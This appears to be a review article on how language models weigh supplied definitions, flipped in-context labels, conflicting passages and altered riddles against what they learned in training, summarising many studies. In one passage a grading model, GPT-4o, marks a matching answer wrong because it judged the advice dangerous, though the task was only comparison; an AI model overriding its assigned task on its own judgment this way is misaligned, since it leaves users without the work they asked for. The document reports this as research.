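In Boolean algebra, where variables are either true or false, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". In one test, the models had to simplify AB + A′B after the prompt redefined AB as A + B. Under the usual meaning, the answer is B, because the expression is true exactly when B is true. Under the new definition, the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Claude applied the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini answered B.

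Thota and colleagues gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini seven redefinition questions, with one attempt at each. Claude and ChatGPT each answered six correctly (85.7%), and Gemini answered five (71.4%). ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware terms than on redefinitions, and the other two did just as badly on questions that left out necessary information, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that redefinitions were the hardest kind of problem for all three models. The study shows that commercial models in 2026 still sometimes reverted to a word's familiar meaning in an elementary problem, but it is too small to show how often.

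Claude made a different kind of error. The prompt stated that a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate; a real NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard behaviour. Thota and colleagues count this as the same type of failure as answering B, but a model that objects to a definition has clearly registered it. The prompt was also ambiguous, since the sentence could be a definition for this problem or a mistake about NAND gates. A test that scores only the final answer can confuse failing to register a definition with registering it but not applying it.

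### Apples that used to be programmers

Translation requires a model to do more with a definition, because it has to produce a whole sentence and fit the word into it. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave new English meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments, then asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. For example, a prompt might define *mǎnóng*, an informal word for a programmer, as "apple". The researchers chose Mandarin and everyday nouns because a model that already knew the words well would make few mistakes from ignorance alone.

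In the first experiment, the supplied meaning came from a different category than the familiar one, and each word appeared in two sentences. One sentence fit the familiar meaning ("I became a *mǎnóng* many years after graduating"), and the other fit the supplied meaning ("These *mǎnóng* are ripe enough to eat"). In the second experiment, both meanings came from the same category, so both fit the sentence. A program searched each translation for accepted English words for either meaning. The figures below give the share of translations that contained only words for the supplied meaning, averaged over the nine models with reasoning modes switched off.

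| How the prompt introduces the definition | Meaning from another category | Meaning from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore any new rule | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| A rule in a language game | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| A newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| A plain dictionary entry | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| Use the entry even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| All five | 75.1% | 79.6% |

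Models usually used the supplied meaning, even when the result was absurd, such as a programmer being a piece of fruit. They used it in 85.9% of the sentences that suited it and in 64.3% of those that suited the familiar meaning.

Some of this effect may have come from the oddness of the sentences rather than from the definition. When Wu and colleagues had the models translate the sentences with no definition, the familiar translation appeared in 85.6% of the sensible sentences but only 71.0% of odd ones such as "These butterflies are ripe enough to eat". In the second experiment, the sentences made sense with either meaning, and the models still used the supplied one 79.6% of the time, so they were not adopting definitions merely to make sense of odd sentences. The rate was 77.8% among words that the same model had translated in the familiar way when it had no definition.

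Common words were harder to redefine than rare ones. In the first experiment, models used the supplied meaning for 70.9% of the most frequent words, 75.3% of the middle group and 79.0% of the least frequent. This fits Wang's results if frequent words have stronger associations. The evidence is indirect, though, because the frequencies came from a Chinese text collection and Wu and colleagues did not measure how strong the associations were in the models.

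Replacing "means" with "may mean" made all nine models use the supplied meaning less often, reducing the overall rate from 75.1% to 57.3%. The rate fell much more in sentences that suited the familiar meaning (from 64.3% to 39.4%) than in those that suited the supplied one (from 85.9% to 75.3%). A careful reader would do roughly the same, using the rest of the sentence to decide whether a tentative definition applies. Both versions linked the same two words, so the models' answers depended on how the prompt stated the definition.

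Repeating the definition, by contrast, had little effect. Two copies in a row gave almost the same result as one (75.5% against 75.1%), and five copies gave a slightly lower result (71.7%). Position mattered more. The rate rose to 86.6% with one copy before the task and another after the sentence, though this layout also put the copies on separate lines, so line breaks may have contributed.

The evidence for some of these conclusions is limited. The study used only one sentence template for each of the five categories, so the effect of context may depend on those sentences. It also tested only nouns and scored each translation by checking for one word, which can be right even when the rest of the translation is poor.

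### When the model should ignore the definition

The first row of the table above shows the opposite failure from the one Redefine was designed to find. The prompt told the model to "Use what you know about Mandarin and ignore any newly created lexical rule" and then gave the definition, so the right translation was the familiar one. Yet seven of the nine models used the supplied meaning more than half the time in both experiments.

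A test that only measures whether a definition overrides a word's usual meaning can't show whether a model follows instructions. A model that adopted every definition it met would get a perfect score. To follow instructions, it would also have to ignore a definition when the prompt told it to.

Wu and colleagues' results can be used to measure the two separately. The table below shows averages over both kinds of sentence in the first experiment for GPT-5.5 and three pairs of smaller and larger models, again without reasoning. The last column shows how much the instruction changed each model's behaviour.

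| Model | Supplied meaning when told to ignore it | Supplied meaning when told to use it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.1% | 99.8% | 70.7 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 96.0% | 43.7 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.1% | 98.6% | 14.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.1% | 93.6% | 27.5 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.6% | 99.2% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 21.5% | 29.0% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B | 51.1% | 71.9% | 20.8 points |

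Gemma-3-27B almost always used the supplied definition instead of the familiar meaning, and did so almost as often when told to ignore the definition. DeepSeek-LLM-7B has the best score in the first column, but it also rarely used the supplied meaning when told to, so its low rate is little evidence that it can follow the instruction. Only GPT-5.5 distinguished clearly between the two instructions, but it still used the unwanted meaning in more than a quarter of cases.

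In every pair that Wu and colleagues tested, the larger model used supplied meanings more often, which is the opposite of the trend on Redefine. But the larger Llama and Gemma models responded less to the instruction than the smaller ones did, and only the larger DeepSeek model responded more. The larger models' greater tendency to adopt definitions is therefore not necessarily an improvement, since it hurts when the definition isn't wanted.

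GPT-5.5's errors depended heavily on which meaning suited the sentence. When told to ignore the definition, it used the supplied meaning in only 2.3% of sentences that suited the familiar meaning, but in 55.8% of those that suited the supplied one. In the second group, following the instruction meant producing sentences such as "These programmers are ripe enough to eat". Without reasoning, the model avoided this more often than not by using the supplied meaning. Together, Wu and colleagues' two experiments show that models use a supplied meaning even when nothing in the sentence calls for it, and use it more when the familiar meaning would make the sentence absurd.

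The result may be partly due to the prompt, which told the model to ignore a rule and then stated that rule as fact. A model may also favour "apple" partly because the word has just appeared, much as a stray word before a question misled BERT. The experiment on position is consistent with this. When Wu and colleagues put one copy of the definition before the task and another after the sentence, models used the unwanted meaning 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.9% for two copies in a row. Only the first copy came with the instruction to ignore it, so the prompt ended with the definition and no reminder.

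Reasoning mode lets a model write down what the instruction requires before it translates, which might help it use the definition only when it applies. GPT-5.5 did improve in this way. When told to ignore the definition, it used the supplied meaning in 0% of translations, down from 29.1% without reasoning, and the familiar meaning in 97.0%, up from 67.7%. Under the other four wordings, it still used the supplied meaning more than 99% of the time.

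Two Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning, the smaller model's use of supplied meanings rose from 56.7% to 98.6% across all five wordings, and the larger model's rose from 88.4% to 99.6%. One of those wordings told the models to ignore the definition. Even if every exception occurred under that wording, the smaller model still used the definition at least 93% of the time when told to ignore it, and the larger model at least 97%. If the test had contained only definitions the models should use, these increases would have looked like large improvements.

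The three models reasoned in different ways and with different limits on length, so the contrast doesn't show what makes reasoning help or hurt. For practical translation, Wu and colleagues advise leaving out dictionary entries known to be wrong, because telling a model to ignore them may not work. In their study, the instruction was enough only for GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

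## Can examples teach a new meaning without a definition?

A prompt can give a word a new meaning without defining it, simply by using it in the new way a few times. Suppose a model receives this text:

- Review: A warm and funny film. Label: negative
- Review: Two hours of tedium. Label: positive
- Review: I loved every minute. Label:

Nothing here explains that "negative" now goes with praise, but a reader who notices the pattern will write "negative" on the last line. Language models can often continue patterns like this, an ability called in-context learning. The model picks up a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

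Researchers call this a flipped-label test. The learned association favours "positive", while the examples support "negative". One answer proves little, since a model that always wrote "negative" would pass, so researchers use many reviews of both kinds and score the answers against the ordinary labels. Accuracy near its usual level means the model kept using the ordinary labels. Accuracy near 50% means it used neither meaning consistently, and accuracy well below 50% means it followed the examples. A model that normally labels 80% of reviews correctly would fall to 20% if it reversed every answer.

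Even a perfect reversal has two possible explanations. The model may have come to treat "negative" as the word for praise, or it may work out the usual label and then give the opposite one.

Two variants help to interpret the results. One gives the examples random labels, which teach no rule, so any drop in accuracy measures how much the correct pairing of inputs and labels mattered. The other uses arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the model has to learn the pairing without interference from a familiar meaning. Invented words serve the same purpose in tests of definitions.

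### Recognising a task or learning it

Early results suggested that models made little use of how the examples paired texts with labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples of each task, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, to models with up to 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Using unrelated texts in the examples lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels to choose from.

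Random labels are uninformative, though, and don't contradict the familiar meaning. In a task with two labels, about half will be right by chance. Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. The classification performance of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J then fell by nearly 10%, but it was still better than with no examples.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran the flipped-label test on several families of models, with 16 examples per label. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels 77.5% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's familiar meaning emerges as models grow.

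Size may not be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but flipped labels only lowered its accuracy to chance, and Jerry Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. Later training also mattered. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's base PaLM model fell as low as 31%, while the versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50%. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest instruction-trained version beat its base model by 9.6 points. The extra training made new labels easier to learn and familiar ones harder to override. The second effect didn't appear in text-davinci-002, though, which also belongs to a family trained on instructions.

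Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained much of this by separating two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and does it the way it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of texts and labels. They measured task recognition with random labels, and task learning with numbers, letters or symbols that they reassigned in every prompt.

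Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels was about the same for models of every size, and adding examples didn't raise it. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary labels, by contrast, rose with both model size and the number of examples. This explains the small effect that Min and colleagues found, since most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer and relied mainly on recognition.

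After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. The same model performed only at chance when Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels. The tasks and prompts differed, but the contrast suggests that the model could learn a new pairing and that the familiar meanings of the flipped labels interfered.

Later work treats task recognition and task learning as partly separate inside the model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples,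 while learning heads attend more to the new text.

### Flipped labels on newer models

The trend with size has partly held up. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports it again in other model families, with and without instruction training, but describes it as larger models being more easily affected by noise. Following the flipped labels is a fault if they are mistakes in the data.

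Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot flip labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero across eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. But this rate counts answers that match both the ordinary label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative, and the following are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples.

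| Task | Ordinary label, after correct examples | Ordinary label, after relabelled examples | New label, after relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| Topic of a news story | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On film reviews, the model chose the ordinary and new meanings almost equally often. On the last two tasks, which have more than two labels, it chose the ordinary label about twice as often as the new one. Every prompt also contained a standard instruction, such as to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which gave the model some reason to keep to the ordinary meaning. Eight examples may also have been too few. Accuracy on sentiment fell by only 5 to 10 points after one flipped example but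 by more than 40 after eight, so more examples might have pushed it well below 50%.

Experiments with more examples support this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped labels for financial news, though it needed many more examples than it did to take on a persona. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, found that inverted labels did badly at first but matched or slightly outperformed ordinary ones as examples were added. In another of its settings, though, ordinary labels stayed well ahead of meaningless ones no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

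Small models do not always fail either. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection, including two with only about 1.2 billion parameters. Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that models in one family, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, use the same internal parts to learn arbitrary labels. Some of these parts suppress the labels' familiar meanings. Their effect grew with model size, as did the models' preference for flipped labels. The ability therefore seems to grow gradually with size rather than appear only in very large models.

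*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels, even at the largest number of examples tested. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. It did very badly when given only examples, and much better when its weights were trained on the task.

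The older finding that random labels do little harm still holds for some tasks. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take sound as input. With shuffled labels, the models recognized emotion in speech about as well as before, but their transcription clearly got worse. The emotion task has only four possible answers, so a few examples can show all of them even if the pairings are wrong, whereas a few examples can't show every possible transcript.

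### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

A text can also give a word a new role without using labels. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words on an arbitrary map and looked for that map in a language model's activations.

They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program then took a random walk on the grid, moving one square left, right, up or down at each step, and listed the words it passed. The model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, was given the list but not the grid, and had to predict the next word. The model's accuracy was the total probability it gave to words the walk could reach in one step.

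At each stage of the walk, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 positions. Each activation in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the 16 averages varied most, then plotted the averages along those directions. The words formed no grid at first, but after a long enough walk their arrangement roughly matched the hidden grid.

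To measure this without relying on a picture, they added up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

E = Σ A(i, j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A lower E means the activations of neighbouring words are closer together. E would also be zero if every word had the same activation, but the plots show that the activations differ. E fell as the walk went on and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

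The familiar meaning was still present in layer 6. When the words lay on a ring with "apple" and "orange" far apart, the activations for these two words were close together in that layer, as one would expect for two fruits. By layer 26, they were on nearly opposite sides.

The model's representation of the days of the week was harder to change. Models already represent the days in a circle in calendar order, and Park and colleagues arranged them in a new ring that linked non-consecutive days. Even in a later layer, the top two directions still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context the model predicted the new neighbours well, so its answers followed the supplied order even though the calendar remained the stronger pattern in its activations.

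### Does the model use the map or copy pairs?

Every two consecutive words in a walk are neighbours, so a model can predict a valid next word without any map. If "bird" once followed "apple", it can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. The attention heads that do this copying are well known and form an induction circuit. One type of head passes on information about the previous word, and another uses it to find what followed the current word earlier.

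*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes this as the simpler explanation. The full model's accuracy was about 0.90. Switching off the 32 heads that most clearly do the second job reduced it to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-word heads reduced it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads left it near 0.85.

The map could be a by-product of the same process. If a head mixes each word's activation with the previous word's, then over a long walk every word picks up an average of its neighbours' activations. A simulation started with 16 random lists of numbers and added to each the average of its neighbours' lists. One round produced a clear grid. This doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, even though the heads are active from the start.

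In a replication reported in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome tested whether the map matters by deleting the three directions that encoded most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random directions had no effect. The answers therefore depend partly on the map, even if copying heads build most of it.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also conclude that both processes operate. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words, and found both layouts in the activations at once, in separate directions. They then used activation patching to insert a late activation from a walk on one layout into a run on the other. The model's preference changed to the first layout, even for word pairs that had not appeared in the second run. This result is weaker evidence against copying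 than it appears, because the first walk was long enough that it almost certainly included those pairs, and the model could have copied them during that walk, before the activation was transferred.

### Using the map for another task

Copying pairs is not enough to answer a question about words that were never next to each other. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with a second puzzle. The model saw a few solved examples, each matching a word with the one two squares below it, and had to do the same for a new word.

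Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters had the layout in their activations but mostly failed to answer the new question. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the four-by-four grid. Even on the original task, they did worse when text separated the walk from the answer. By the working definition of awareness, these models represented the layout, but their answers to the new question depended on it weakly at best.

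The commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues then gave the two Gemini models the position of every word, and both solved the puzzle almost perfectly. So they had worked out the rule from the solved examples but failed to get a usable layout from the walk.

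Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved the predictions of nine models from seven families by putting complete solved cases before the test. Each case had its own walk, its own arrangement of words, the matching puzzle and the answers. The cases helped even when their grid had a different shape from the one in the test. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three cases, all with the words in the same places.

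The solved cases did not give the models a better map, since a simple program could read which words were neighbours from the activations equally well with 0 cases or 32. But the map moved into almost entirely different directions, and deleting it there did more harm than deleting it when there were no solved cases. Matsutani and colleagues compared this only with deleting random directions, so deleting the map may also have removed other information useful for the task. Still, the experiment suggests that the models originally failed because they did not use the layout, and that examples of its use can correct this. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) interprets examples in the same way for models that also read images. If a few examples change the answer while the weights stay the same, the model already had the ability but did not use it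 by default.

### Examples compared with definitions

Examples can teach a model a new meaning when a definition fails to. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested definitions and examples on political texts that social scientists sort with a codebook, a document that defines each category. They moved the definitions to different category names, so that the description of a rally, for example, could appear under "march". On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B chose the category that fitted the new definitions 10.75% of the time and the original category 55.80% of the time. Random choice among the eight categories would fit the new definitions 12.5% of the time.

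The model followed the new definitions substantially more often when given examples whose labels matched them. Training the model on the original data strengthened the original categories in every case. Definitions alone failed here, although models in Wu and colleagues' translation study usually adopted a plain dictionary entry. This may be because each prompt in that study redefined one noun, while the codebook swapped several long descriptions among names that kept their ordinary meanings.

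A model may learn something quite shallow from the examples. In two of the three text collections, retrieving examples similar to the new text greatly improved accuracy with the ordinary labels. A program that simply chose the most common label among those examples achieved 74 to 93% of the same improvement. A model can thus give the right label by copying it from a similar example, without getting better at recognising the category in an unusual text.

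Examples also fit more than one rule. The reviews at the start of this section fit both "negative means praise" and "give the wrong answer", and more reviews of the same kind would not show which is meant. A definition can state the intended rule, and it applies to cases that no example resembles. It can also be much shorter. The Gemini models could not work out a grid reliably from a walk of 1,500 tokens, but a list of 16 or 25 positions was enough.

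A definition and a solved example work well together because they supply different things. The solved example that helped the largest PaLM model on the Redefine task showed the model that it should use the definition. The example couldn't have supplied the new meaning, because the definition already had.

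## When do familiar facts, riddles and stray words win over the text?

A prompt can conflict with training without redefining a word. It can state a fact that differs from the one the model learned, or change one detail of a famous puzzle, and the model may answer from what it learned instead of from the text. The opposite error can also occur, where a word irrelevant to the question changes the answer.

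### Replacing a name in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They then asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War, and it answered "Germany" despite the change.

A program made thousands of such conflicts by swapping in names of the same type. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and then counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute, or something else. From these counts they calculated a memorisation ratio:

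memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gave the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, its ratio would be 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes answers in the third group, although models often gave them when the passage was altered.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested versions of Google's T5, which they trained to answer questions from a passage. After training on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the model rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news stories, it returned to the original answer up to 75% of the time. This tendency also rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Awkward wording in the altered passages explains only a little of this, since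 human graders picked out the substitute as the answer in 82% of those they checked, compared with 91% for the original name in unaltered passages.

How often a model answers from memory instead of the text depends partly on its training. Longpre and colleagues trained their models with one retrieved passage per question, which did not always contain the answer, so relying on memory sometimes helped. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with several passages per question rarely repeated memorised answers. Its memorisation ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

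Replacing one name in a passage can also make it incoherent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. when asked for the capital of the USA. The sentence still contains two strong cues for Washington, and a careful reader might take "London" for a mistake.

Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage to support each wrong answer. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and places the royal palace there. They kept a passage only if a second program judged that it supported the wrong answer and the tested model had kept its own answer when shown the text it had written to support it. When a coherent false passage was the only evidence, the eight models they tested were highly receptive to it. Much of the earlier resistance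 therefore came from how researchers had built the passages.

When the prompt included a passage for each side, the models tended to keep their original answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but when the text supports both answers, it is reasonable to use prior knowledge to choose between them.

### How far a passage moves an answer

The memorisation ratio counts final answers, so it misses a passage that moves a model from 99% to 60% confidence in the same answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the whole change in probabilities with two scores. The persuasion score belongs to a context *c* placed before a question *q*, and sums over every possible answer *a*:

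persuasion(c, q) = Σ P(a | c, q) × log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

Here P(a | c, q) is the probability of the answer after that context, and P(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and averages persuasion over the contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ P(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Suppose two contexts are equally common. In one, the first person hugs the second, and in the other, the first person hits the second. The probabilities below are invented.

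| Question | "Yes" after the hug | "Yes" after the blow | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Susie and Alia friends? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 nats |
| Are Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort friends? | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 nats |

For Susie and Alia, the average probability of "yes" is 0.5. After the hug, "yes" contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or 0.53, and "no" contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or −0.16, which gives a persuasion score of 0.37 nats. The blow swaps the two probabilities, so it scores the same. With two possible answers, the maximum is 0.69 nats, reached when the context completely determines the answer. For Harry and Voldemort, the context has little effect because the model already strongly favors one answer.

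Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 types of question. Half of the people, places and other things named in the questions were real and half were invented. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types when the questions were open-ended, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size. Susceptibility also fell as the name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Rare pairs had both high and low scores, while very common pairs had mostly low ones. So frequent co-occurrence limits how far a context can move an answer, but co-occurrence counts don't reliably predict susceptibility for a single question.

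Persuasion scores also have a weakness, because they measure the size of a change but not its direction. A context that shifts a model from its answer to nonsense can score as high as one that shifts it to the stated fact. In only 59% of the open question types and 34% of the yes-or-no ones, contexts that switched the model to their answer scored significantly higher than those that left its answer unchanged. A later paper from Du's group, *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025), addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the probabilities toward a chosen set of probabilities, such as certainty about the stated answer.

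### The same passage under different instructions

Whether a model should follow the passage depends on what the user wants. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflicting facts the same and changed the task. They first established each model's own answer, for example that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly (the gravity of Mars made the grooves), or contradicted it absurdly (a witch held a dance party there).

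When the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted their beliefs. When they had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs. The drop was largest for GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, which scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its beliefs.

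When the models had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge, they relied too much on the passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and only 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted what it knew. Because the same model relied too much on memory under a different instruction, it makes little sense to say that it favors either memory or the text in general.

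These gaps somewhat overstate the interference. When the passage agrees with the model's belief, either source leads to the right answer, so this condition is easier than a neutral control on a topic unknown to the model would be. This difference in difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did much worse with a plausible contradiction than with an absurd one, even though the instruction had made both irrelevant.

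Repeating the contradictory passage made models follow it more, which helped when they were supposed to use it. But in the translation study described earlier, repeating a definition had almost no effect, so repetition does not reliably strengthen a prompt.

The problem also affects the models that researchers use to grade other models' answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade an answer about treating toothache at home, which repeated a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", meaning that one can treat a toothache at home, and the graded answer agreed. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The medical objection was sound, but the grade was an error because the task was to compare the two answers.

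### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In a puzzle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and the puzzle is hard for people who picture surgeons as men.

An altered version of the surgeon riddle begins "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father says" and continues with the usual words, ending with "How is this possible?" Nothing is left to solve, because the surgeon is the boy's father. In a shared conversation, Mistral AI's chatbot Le Chat nevertheless answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and said that the riddle challenges the assumption that surgeons are male.

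Memory of the famous surgeon riddle is the most obvious cause. If so, the error should depend on the familiar scene and occur even when the text no longer poses a puzzle. Ludditus' blog post *claudes dirty secrets* (2025) describes such a case. The surgeon says "I *can* operate on this boy!", which raises no contradiction, yet OpenAI's o3 still explained that the surgeon is his mother. A cleaner test would keep the logic and change the scene. If a baker who is a girl's father refuses to judge her cake, and the model has no trouble saying who the baker is, then its difficulty with the surgeon comes from the riddle.

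The association between surgeons and men can't explain the error, because it favours "father", the right answer here. The model may instead have learned to associate questions that look like tests of gender bias with answers that feature a woman, and Le Chat's explanation fits that idea. But the famous riddle is itself such a question, so distinguishing this broader association from memory of the riddle would require other bias questions with unfamiliar wording.

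A third possibility is that the model misread the sentence by failing to connect "the boy's father" with the surgeon. To check this, one can ask it separately whether the surgeon in the sentence is a man or a woman. A model that answers "a man" can extract the fact, though it may not do so when the riddle's last line follows. Ludditus reports a partly correct reading, in which Claude Sonnet 4 concluded that the boy must have two fathers. This answer is consistent with the surgeon being male, but the second father comes from the original story, since the altered text mentions only one.

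*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, compares the error to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah, even though they usually know it is. The paper argues that isolated failures of this sort, in people or models, are weak evidence that a capacity is missing.

Shared conversations are also weak evidence of how common the error is, because people share the striking ones. A more systematic study by Soffer, Sorin and colleagues used altered puzzles and medical ethics cases. The items included an adapted surgeon riddle, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group that co-led the study. Mind Matters (2025) reports that the team put each question to seven models ten times. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that the models sometimes missed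 the changes and usually reverted to the well-known answers.

Anthropic evidently knew of the problem. Its 2025 instructions to Claude, quoted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025), require the model to copy out every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the puzzle is a new variant. Copying the premises puts any altered detail into the context a second time, close to the answer. Willison suggests reading such instructions as a list of what earlier models got wrong.

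### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 30 pairs of riddles, not including the surgeon riddle. In one genuine riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday.

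Nine models answered every item ten times without a reasoning mode, giving a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults answered six items each. The last column gives the share of genuine riddles that a model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
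| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 3–43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

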